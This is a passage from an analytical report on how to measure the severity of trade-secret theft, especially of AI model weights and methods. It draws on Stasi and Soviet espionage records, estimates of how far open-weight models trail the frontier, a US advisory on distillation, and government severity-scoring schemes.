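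Even for the rival company, *C* is what the thief would have to spend today, while the owner's accounts show what the owner spent in the past. The two can differ a great deal in AI, where the cost of reproducing a given model falls quickly. It is reasonable to count the cost of failed experiments, even though they didn't produce the final design, because a thief who copies the design avoids having to repeat them.

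Deciding how much of the development cost to assign to the stolen files is harder. Model weights are an easy case because they are the finished product. Ding's documents described parts of a system that Google had built over a decade, and a court would have had to decide what fraction of that decade's work they contained. The prosecution's phrase "huge parts" could support an expert's estimate of either 30% or 80%.

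Development cost is a poor measure of what the owner loses to theft. That money is spent whether or not anyone steals the result, and the future profit at risk may be much more or much less. Suppose two researchers spend a month and $50,000 finding a way to halve the cost of training a model. If a rival steals the method, the owner may lose an advantage worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the owner may lose very little if the rival steals a model that cost $300 million to develop and was about to be retired.

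Development cost is a good enough measure to show that an AI company should worry more about its model weights than about its staff list. It is much less useful for deciding which of two expensive secrets needs more protection, because a video game and a missile guidance system that each cost $300 million to develop would get the same score.

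## The thief's gain: evidence from Cold War espionage

Development cost is an estimate of what a thief saved. A more direct measure of the thief's gain is what its economy produced with the stolen information. Researchers can rarely use this measure, because thieves don't disclose what they took. East Germany is an exception. Its foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent home, and the database survived the collapse of the state by luck.

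*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the archive to estimate what the East German economy gained from two decades of spying on the West. An earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the archive and the method in detail, but its estimates differ from the published ones.

### The Stasi's catalogue

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, recruited mostly mid-level engineers and scientists at Western companies. Between 1968 and 1989, its database recorded 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants. For each item, an evaluator noted the date, the source and a few keywords, such as "Microelectronics" or "Nuclear Power Plant". The evaluator then passed the material to state companies and laboratories that might use it.

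Companies could also place orders. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology and a sample in 1988, and the Stasi recorded the order as partly filled.

Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign items to 16 industries. About 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics, three times the number for chemicals. They then calculated total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery, for each industry in both countries. This is a demanding test of a stolen secret, because the secret can raise productivity only if the industry uses it.

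### From items to productivity

The American Economic Association has published a chart from the study in which East German computer production moves closely with the number of reports on microprocessors. This match alone proves little, because the government was investing heavily in computers at the time and might have produced more of them without any spying.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore compared each industry with itself over time, after removing whatever affected all industries in a given year. They also allowed for the number of patents in each country and for how far behind East Germany already was. The central result of the 2017 version is:

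*change in the productivity gap over three years = −0.049 × items received + other factors*

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. "Items received" means the number received over the previous three years per million euros of the industry's output. An increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items) narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 6.9 percentage points. The published version's figure is 7.3 points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

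The Stasi might still have sent its spies into industries that East Germany expected to catch up anyway, in which case some of the progress attributed to espionage would have happened without it. To try to address this, Glitz and Meyersson first used the flow of information predicted from informants already working in 1970, because the Stasi had not placed them with the priorities of the 1980s in mind. They also examined what happened after a productive informant stopped delivering, perhaps because of retirement or job loss. Both methods gave larger effects (0.066 and 0.121) than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance.

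They also repeated the calculation for 18 other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's material. If the flow of items merely reflected changes in West German industry, it should have appeared to help France or Japan as well. They found no significant narrowing of the gap for any of the 18.

The published study estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implies about 6%. The estimate is imprecise, since it more than doubled between versions, but both versions found a real gain that was small compared with the productivity gap between the two countries. In 1989 West German industry was still about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry.

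In computers and electronics, East Germany fell further behind despite those reports. West German productivity was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that it would have been 6.6 times as high without espionage. East Germany gained a great deal from spying in this industry, but anyone who judged the spying by whether the country caught up would have called it a failure.

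### A few items did most of the work

From 1980 the Stasi graded items by quality. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect of each grade separately, and filled in missing grades from the informant's average:

| Stasi's grade | Share of graded items | Estimated narrowing of the gap, per item per million euros of output |
|---|---|---|
| Very valuable | 2.8% | 3.59 |
| Valuable | 23.8% | none detectable |
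| Average | 66.1% | none detectable |
| Low value | 5.8% | 0.31 |

The figure for "very valuable" items is more than 70 times the 0.049 for items in general. Puzzlingly, low-value items appear to have helped more than items in the two grades above them. Either the evaluators sometimes failed to recognise useful material or the estimates for individual grades are unreliable. The result for the top grade is much larger, and the published study also concludes that relatively few high-quality items drove the returns.

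Suppose a spy agency steals 1,000 documents one year, 28 of them very valuable, and 2,000 the next, 14 of them very valuable. The number of stolen documents doubles, but the agency's gain falls by about half.

A plain count of items worked in the main equation because good items arrived mixed in with the rest, so an industry that received thousands more items usually received more good ones too. This averaging doesn't help with a single theft. The most productive informant, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344 items, while the median informant delivered four. One of those four could have been worth more than most of the 5,344 combined. Likewise, the number of documents Linwei Ding copied from Google is no guide to what Google's rivals could have done with them.

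The value of an item also depended on how far East Germany trailed the West. Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four groups by the size of this gap. The effect per item was 0.388 in the group where East Germany was closest, 0.128 and 0.065 in the next two, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the group where it was furthest behind. The same drawing would be worth several times as much to engineers who already nearly understood it. A severity estimate based on the thief's gain therefore has to include a judgement of the thief's competence, which the victim of a quiet theft usually cannot make.

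### What Moscow thought it had saved

The Soviet Union measured the gains from its technological espionage in roubles and years saved. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the system worked. Weapons designers submitted requests for Western documents and equipment to the Military-Industrial Commission, which brought together the heads of the defence ministries. The Commission turned approved requests into shopping lists for the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Each year it reported to the Communist Party's leadership how many requests the collectors had satisfied and how much research money this had saved.

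For 1976 to 1980, the savings came to 1.4 billion roubles. In one of the largest single successes, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved the Soviet aviation and radar industries about five years of research and development that would have cost $55 million in the United States.

The Soviet figures support the East German evidence that most stolen material is of little use. Collectors obtained more than 400,000 technical documents in the five years, and Soviet projects used about a fifth of them. Of the requests that collectors fully satisfied, Soviet officials rated only 5% to 10% as the most significant for military research.

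There are good reasons to distrust the reported savings. A design bureau that reported large savings could expect the Commission to approve its next request, and the KGB could use the same figures to show its worth to the Party. Nobody in the chain benefited from admitting that a theft had been useless. The figures were also very hard to check, because they depended on how long the research would have taken without the stolen documents.

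The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers generally inflated savings to enhance their role, but it still judged these figures conservative because they probably left out capital costs, such as new laboratories, and covered only some of the acquisitions. That is a fair point, but the Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, and a large Soviet gain helped its case. It also had its own successes to report. In 1986 it claimed that illegal exports the United States had stopped the year before might have saved the Soviet military as much as $12 billion over a decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East bloc illegally tried to acquire critical Western technology*. That figure depends on what Soviet engineers would have done with goods they never received.

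Saving research costs was never the programme's main purpose, and the Soviet accounts of those savings leave out improvements in weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to field a new weapon, and used the stolen technology to make the weapon better. Judged by savings alone, the programme could even look like a waste of money. The Commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for buying Western documents and equipment, or roughly 2.5 billion over the five years, compared with 1.4 billion in savings. It probably didn't spend the whole fund, since collectors filled only about a third of requests each year.

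An agency's estimate of its own success can also be lower than an outsider's. Horst Vogel, who led the Stasi's technical espionage, put its yearly benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks by the end of the 1980s. The 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's study implies a benefit of about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988, and East German marks were worth much less. The study's figure includes the lasting effect of everything stolen since 1970, which may explain much of the difference, but the figure may also be too high.

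### Gains and losses that do not match

Even an accurate figure for the thief's gain would not measure what the victims lost. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage raised productivity in East Germany but had no detectable effect on West German productivity. The two economies sold goods in largely separate markets, so an East German company using a stolen West German process rarely took the original owner's customers.

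Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, found almost the reverse in cases of espionage against American companies. They collected 164 publicly known attempts and attributed about four-fifths of them to China. Within five years of the start of a successful theft, the victim's revenue fell by about 40% relative to other companies in its industry. Revenue did not fall in the 38 cases where the spy failed to deliver anything. This is good evidence that the thefts did the damage, but it is not conclusive, because a badly run company might be both easier to rob and more likely to decline.

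American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years. If China had gained what these companies lost, its exports in those industries should have risen, but Kao and Tadepalli found no matching Chinese gain in the world market. Chinese companies may instead have used the technology to replace imports at home, which export figures would not show. The researchers could not study the suspected thieves directly, because only 27 cases involved a publicly traded company as the suspect. Many of the others involved small start-ups, universities or government agencies.

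A fall of 40% is surprisingly large, and it comes from thefts that were detected and made public, which may have been unusually serious. The whole effect on revenue came from cases where the victim claimed above-median damages. Victims may therefore judge their losses better than sceptics assume, although a company whose sales are falling sharply also has more reason to claim a large sum.

Together, the two studies are a strong argument against using the thief's gain to measure the owner's loss, or the reverse, because a thief can gain without hurting the owner and an owner can lose heavily even when nobody can find what the thief gained.

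### Why copying is hard

East German and Soviet engineers often had the right documents but still could not make the product. Much of what a manufacturer knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and never fully write down. A chip designer's files may specify a layer's thickness to the nanometre but not describe how an experienced technician recognises that a batch is going wrong.

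The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that Soviet basic research was sound, but that the Soviets were weak at turning advanced devices into products that factories could make in quantity. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they reused its part number, but the Office expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master each step of production. That would take longer with every generation and require better Western equipment, which was subject to export controls.

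East Germany had the same difficulty. In a passage on the security news site OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis writes that the country had early successes, such as copying the IBM 360 mainframe, but failed when it turned to advanced memory chips. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to technical dead ends too.

Copying can also weaken the thief's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries applied for fewer patents after receiving more stolen information. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson says in the same OODA Loop passage. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." A country that copies has to wait for someone else to decide what to build next. Part of the thief's early gain is therefore offset by weaker skills later, and a measure that covers only the first few years would overstate the benefit.

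In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy even as computers have made spying easier. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its makers discover many problems only by building and testing it, and the knowledge of how to fix them is spread across large organisations. Their main modern example is China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had particular difficulty with the engines.

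### Model weights run as delivered

The argument about weapons applies well to chip designs and to documents like the ones Ding took, which a thief still has to turn into hardware, but it is much weaker for model weights, which are ready to run.

Published weights are the best evidence for this. Many companies and universities run models that others trained, without help from the engineers who made them. Training a frontier model takes much tacit knowledge, but the weights contain the results of that knowledge.

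Stolen weights would be somewhat harder to use than published ones, which usually come with software and instructions. The owner might have adapted the model to its own chips and to programs the thief did not take. These are ordinary engineering problems that a capable team could probably solve, since it can check its work by seeing whether the model gives sensible answers, whereas a Soviet factory had no such quick test for a jet engine.

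Equipment limits the thief's gain more than skill does. A few machines may be enough to run one copy of a stolen model for a small group, but serving millions of customers requires data centres. A government without many advanced chips could use the model for intelligence work or weapons research but gain little commercially. A single copy might be enough for a criminal group.

A thief who relies on stolen weights may have to steal again when they become outdated, because weights contain little explicit guidance on how to train a better model. But unlike the radar documents, which could not do any of the Soviet engineers' work for them, a capable stolen model can write software and help with research, including research on its successor. The East German estimate of a modest gain from an average item is therefore a poor guide to the value of weights, which would belong with the 2.8% of items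 that the Stasi graded "very valuable".

### National totals

The best-known estimates of espionage losses cover whole countries. In 2013 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body led by former US officials, put the cost to the United States at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In 2017 it updated the estimate to between $225 billion and $600 billion.

Most of that range comes from one multiplication. The Commission took the American economy as $18 trillion and assumed that the theft of trade secrets cost between 1% and 3% of it:

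*$18 trillion × 1% = $180 billion*

*$18 trillion × 3% = $540 billion*

Estimates for counterfeit goods and pirated software account for nearly all the rest. The percentages came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. The study lacked direct measurements of trade-secret theft, so it used the size of other illicit activities, such as corruption and drug trafficking, as a share of the economy as a proxy.

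There is no strong reason why stealing a chip design should cost the same share of national income as selling cocaine. The method also implies that if the economy grows by 5%, the loss from espionage grows by 5% too, even if all spying has stopped. Other estimates are far lower. Glitz and Meyersson cite an FBI figure of around $19 billion a year for industrial espionage against the United States, less than a tenth of the low end of the Commission's range.

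Such totals have still been influential. Keith Alexander, then head of the US National Security Agency, called the loss of industrial information and intellectual property through cyber espionage the "greatest transfer of wealth in history". "Transfer" implies that the thieves received what the victims lost, but Kao and Tadepalli could find no evidence that they did. A national total also doesn't help us judge a single incident, because nobody knows how many thefts it covers or how unequal they were. In *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*, Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond observe that much of the discussion has been about how much theft is occurring, and they propose modelling the long-run consequences.

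Starting from individual companies avoids the arbitrary percentage, but the results can be just as fragile. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of Data Breaches on Firm Outcomes* (2018), Christos Makridis and Benjamin Dean matched two public lists of breaches, one from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and one from the US health department, to the financial accounts of publicly traded companies. They then tested whether companies that lost more records were less productive.

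In the health department's data, breaches with 10% more records were associated with about 0.2% lower productivity, but there was no link in the Clearinghouse's data. The health result was no longer statistically significant when Makridis and Dean compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies. When they restricted the health data to thefts and losses of equipment or files, the estimated productivity difference rose to 1.1%. They had only nine observations for hacking, and companies with larger breaches appeared to earn more revenue per worker, a result they dismissed as spurious.

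Makridis and Dean blamed the data more than the companies' resilience. Firms may avoid reporting breaches in bad years, and a year with no reported breach may have had one that nobody noticed. They concluded that the public lists of breaches were not reliable enough to establish what breaches do to companies. Their work is therefore weak evidence that breaches are harmless, and no evidence about quiet theft, because they measured each breach by its number of records. Kao and Tadepalli, by contrast, left out cases in which the thief took only customer data.

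## Lead time: how many months of advantage a theft removes

Soviet officials reported that the F-18 radar documents had saved about five years of research, as well as money. A severity measure can use the time directly. Lead time is how long a rival would need to reach the owner's present capability, and the severity of a theft is how much of that time it removes:

*lead time removed = rival's arrival date without the theft − its arrival date with the theft*

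To measure lost lead time, an analyst has to define when the rival has caught up. For an AI model, that could be the day the rival has both a model that matches the owner's on a chosen set of tests and enough chips to run it for its own purposes. This measure doesn't depend on personal records or invoices, and it is the same whether or not the owner ever discovers the theft. A theft removes no lead time if the thief can't use the files.

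### A rival nine months behind

A rival of the AI company with the $300 million model would match that model in nine months through its own work (the dates here are invented). A spy copies the weights today. If the rival already has the chips to run the model, its engineers might need a month to get it working, so the theft removes eight months of the company's lead. If the rival has to wait until month six for chips, the theft removes only three.

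Suppose the owner keeps working in the meantime and finishes a better model in month six and another in month 12. The rival, still nine months behind, would match them in months 15 and 21. Stolen weights are a copy of one finished model, so in this simple example they don't help the rival match the later models any sooner. If the spy also takes the owner's training methods, and they save the rival four months of research, the rival matches each later model four months sooner. The table shows the months of lead time removed.

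| What the spy takes | Rival's chips | Present model | Next model | Model after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | already has them | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights | arrive in month six | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights and methods | already has them | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Weights and methods | arrive in month six | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Methods | already has them | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An analyst who looked only at the present model would score the weights twice as high as the methods, and would see no extra harm in losing both. Adding up each row doesn't solve this, because the total depends on how many future models the analyst includes.

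The zeros are probably too low, because a rival can use a stolen model to help research its successor and can learn some of the methods behind the model from its weights. But if the rival neglects its own research, as East German industries seem to have done, the true figures could be negative.

How long a rival waits for chips depends partly on its country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). China's share is ample for a government laboratory, but a Chinese company that wanted to compete for customers worldwide might well have to wait for chips.

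### Why methods last longer than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An owner can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods exist in code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and a rival can pick one up from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They are often compact, and they work in many models. The method that halved training costs in the earlier example might fit in a paragraph, so counting stolen gigabytes would be even more misleading for methods than for weights.

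A rival nine months behind has at most about nine months of the owner's discoveries left to learn. The RAND team's warning that a theft of insights "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries" therefore can't be right for a close competitor, though it is plausible for a government just starting out.

A rival further behind has more to gain in principle, but in the East German data the industries furthest behind gained the least from each stolen item. Stealing methods therefore probably removes the most lead time when the thief is well behind but already trains large models. A group that has never trained one would gain much more from stolen weights than from stolen methods.

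### How a stolen model loses value

The lead that stolen weights provide also shrinks with time, because matching a given model keeps getting cheaper. If the cost falls sixfold a year, then:

*cost of matching the model after t years = $300 million ÷ 6^t*

That gives $50 million after one year and about $8 million after two. The cost halves a little faster than every five months.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and placed all the models and tests on one scale:

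*expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. With every model on the same scale, researchers can estimate how much less computing power newer models need to reach a given capability.

Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year for algorithms, and adds that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year. Since the two effects multiply, there are four versions of the sum:

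| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms, lower estimate) | $100 million | $33 million |
| 3.9-fold (with cheaper chips) | $77 million | $20 million |
| 6-fold (algorithms, higher estimate) | $50 million | $8 million |
| 7.8-fold (with cheaper chips) | $38 million | $5 million |

RAND's 2026 report also uses a rate of roughly threefold, but that figure describes language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues included models up to late 2025, so the higher rate is probably closer to the current rate.

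All four versions assume that the whole $300 million was spent on computing power, but salaries and data don't get six times cheaper every year. If computing made up half the cost and the other costs stayed the same, matching the model after a year would cost $175 million instead of $50 million.

They also assume that the rival knows about the improvements. Some of the progress comes from methods that developers keep secret, which don't lower a rival's costs unless it learns about them. Stealing these methods therefore makes it cheaper for the rival to match models it has not stolen.

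A single scale also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A rival's own model could match a stolen one on average and still lack the ability the thief wanted.

This loss of value applies to competition. As Nevo pointed out, a stolen model stays just as useful for misuse.

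### How far behind the free models are

Once somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as the stolen one, anyone with enough chips can match it at almost no cost by downloading them. The release date is therefore, in effect, the latest date by which a rival would have caught up without stealing.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a company publishes an equally good model in month three. The rival would need a month to set it up, so it would have the model running in month four without any theft. Stealing the weights would then remove three months of lead time instead of the eight calculated earlier.

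Three months is a realistic figure for the lead a theft could remove. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day a major open-weight model with that score became available for download. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

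Even this simple measurement depends on which date is used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had already offered the model through its own service on October 23, and the gap on that date was 52 days.

The choice of test affects the estimated gap even more. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability from January 2026 onward at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better measure of how far behind a rival is.

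GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By contrast, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the earlier GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general capability. It rated the model's overall capability as similar to that of a model from December 2025, and its cyber capability as similar to that of one from February 2026.

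These gaps are between published models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A spy who copies a model before its release gains those extra months too, so the gap between public models is a low estimate of the lead a well-placed thief could remove.

An owner can use a lead of a few months to strengthen defenses, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, so Anthropic first gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with similar abilities and weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in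 that comparison, but a five-month gap is close to the independent estimates. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, the defenders would have lost nearly all their head start.

### Why a shrinking gap does not prove theft

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Theft could have narrowed the gap, but so could better research by the companies that were behind, or a decision by the leading companies to hold back their best models.

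The general gap has not clearly shrunk. It averaged around three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Short gaps also aren't new. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024 by Meta, which had plenty of its own chips and researchers.

Companies can also close a gap without theft by building openly on each other's work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers that base products on Chinese open models.

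Nor does a gap that stays the same, or even widens, prove that no theft occurred, as East Germany's computer industry showed.

### The American advisory on distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American ones, in violation of the American companies' terms of use (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, companies that do this have "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training a frontier model.

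The advisory's summary reports that the Chinese companies took billions of tokens in millions of requests, but it doesn't estimate how many months or dollars this saved them. Like a count of lost records, these figures show that the activity was large but not how much it helped the companies.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more DeepSeek would have spent, or how much longer it would have taken, without the data.

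Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either model came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear until September. The list may include material for later updates of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The accusation could still be true, but the advisory is hard to use for estimating lead time, because answers that DeepSeek collected after it released a model can't have brought that release forward.

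Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu. According to an American official's account in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, they called it a standard technique for developing AI and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

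In the same story, a US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources are anonymous, and neither side is neutral. The US government was tightening its limits on chip sales to China at the time, and Chinese developers would rather people credited their engineers.

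Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a little evidence for the second view. Moonshot deployed it 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score, which left little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from earlier American models, but it probably needed considerable skill of its own to catch up that quickly.

Distillation has some of the lasting value of stolen methods. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then keep the answer and train its own model on it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A developer can reuse such a collection to train its next model, but it will need new answers once its own models are as good as the one that produced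 the old answers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The date nobody observes

The main weakness of lead time as a measure is that an analyst may be able to see when a rival catches up after a theft, but can only estimate when it would have caught up without one.

The US agencies say that Moonshot trained its earlier model, Kimi K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier at its release, but that gap doesn't show how much lead time distillation removed. Without that data, the model might have been 100 days behind, in which case distillation removed five days of lead time, or 275 days behind, in which case it removed about six months.

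A comparison with a company that did not copy would help, much as Glitz and Meyersson checked their East German results against 18 other countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those three months can't simply be attributed to distillation, because Amazon and Moonshot have different engineers, budgets and aims, and nobody knows how far behind Moonshot would be if it had never used an American model's answers. Too few companies train models near the frontier to average out such differences.

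After a quiet theft, the analyst may not know when the thief actually gained the capability either, because a government that runs a stolen model in secret has no reason to announce it.

Reports should therefore give lead time as a range. If the rival in the worked example might be six to 12 months behind, stealing the weights removes five to 11 months, assuming the rival has the chips and no equally good open-weight model appears first. The range will include zero if the uncertainty about the rival's position is larger than the rival's likely gain.

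An analyst also has to convert months into money to compare the theft with lost laptops. Suppose the AI company earns an extra $10 million to $40 million in profit for each month it stays ahead of this rival, and would lose all of that extra profit once the rival caught up. Losing five months at the lower rate would cost the company $50 million, and losing 11 months at the higher rate would cost it $440 million. The higher figure is almost nine times the lower, and even the higher figure leaves out harm to anyone but the company.

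## Ranking thefts by what they make possible

An ordered scale only has to rank worse thefts above lesser ones, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a lost month. Governments have graded their own secrets this way for decades, and researchers and security agencies now grade hacking incidents on similar scales.

### Grading a secret before anyone steals it

The US government grades secrets by the damage that disclosing them would do to national security. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". The official who chooses the level must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt between two.

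A secret's classification grade is set before any theft, so it doesn't depend on when the owner discovers the theft, what the investigators charge or what the secret cost to produce. Even a single sentence can be Top Secret if it names an agent abroad.

The order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations, so a company's lost profits count only if they weaken one of those. It also applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most companies' model weights. But its test of what a foreign government could do with the information would still suit weights well.

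After a government discovers a serious leak, its intelligence agencies may write a damage assessment. They try to establish what the spy could reach, what the other side received and what it has done with the material. In 1999 US agencies assessed China's theft of American nuclear weapons secrets, including basic design information on the W88, a modern submarine-launched warhead. They judged that the theft had probably sped up China's weapons programme by letting it avoid less promising designs. But they thought China was more likely to use the information to guide its own work than to copy American warheads, and they saw no new Chinese deployment resulting from the theft.

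That assessment put no dollar figure on the damage, and adding one would have made it less useful. It distinguished what China had obtained from what China could do with it, which no measure based on the victim's costs does. The method is hard to apply elsewhere, though, because it requires good intelligence on the thief. Even the team that did it could not determine how much weapons information China had, or whether it had any blueprints.

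### A score out of 100

There are too many hacking incidents to assess each one, so agencies use quicker methods. In 2016 a presidential directive set out a 0-to-5 severity scale for cyber incidents in the United States. The directive gave no standard way to place an incident on the scale, according to *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

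The National Cyber Incident Scoring System supplies such a method. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promises federal agencies a rating from this system within an hour of receiving their report, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. An analyst chooses an answer in each of eight categories. Each answer has a score and each category has a weight, and *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the result as a weighted average between 0 and 100. If every answer is also scored from 0 to 100, then:

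*incident score = sum of (answer's score × category's weight) ÷ sum of the weights*

The incident score then determines a colour-coded priority level. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its values are illustrative and differ from the ones the government uses. The table therefore gives every category the same weight, and uses invented scores to show how two careful analysts might rate the same quiet theft of model weights.

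| Category | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the company's operations | 0 | 0 |
| What the intruder did | 100 | 100 |
| Where in the network | 40 | 80 |
| Who the intruder is | 40 | 100 |
| Information affected | 50 | 50 |
| Difficulty of recovery | 0 | 100 |
| Other sectors that depend on the victim | 20 | 40 |
| Importance of the victim | 30 | 90 |
| Average | 35 | 70 |

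The analysts disagree most about recovery. The first notes that every system works normally, so there is nothing to restore, while the second notes that the company can never get the stolen copy back. Both readings are reasonable. The analysts also disagree about whether the intruder works for a state, which the victim of a quiet theft often doesn't know.

CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* criticises the scoring system for relying on expert judgement where it lacks predefined criteria, which can make its scores inconsistent. CSIS's own proposal has clearer rules but returns to measuring financial loss and the number of people affected. It would rate the economic impact of an incident in the United States as high if the incident caused a loss of more than $157 million or affected more than 72 million people.

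Averaging can understate a theft's danger even when analysts agree on the scores. With eight equally weighted categories, a theft that scores 100 for the information affected and zero for everything else gets 12.5. However dangerous the stolen secret is, the average can't go higher while the other seven scores are zero. Different weights would change this limit but not remove it.

CISA has a good reason to include those other categories, because it uses the score to decide which incidents need help first. A hospital whose computers have stopped working needs help more urgently than a company whose files were stolen last month. But the score is misleading as a measure of which incident was more important to prevent.

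### Level three out of ten

Political scientists built the other two scales to study conflict between states. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, by Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues, covers hacking between pairs of rival countries. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, written by the dataset's creators, reports that the second version has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, 61% of them espionage.

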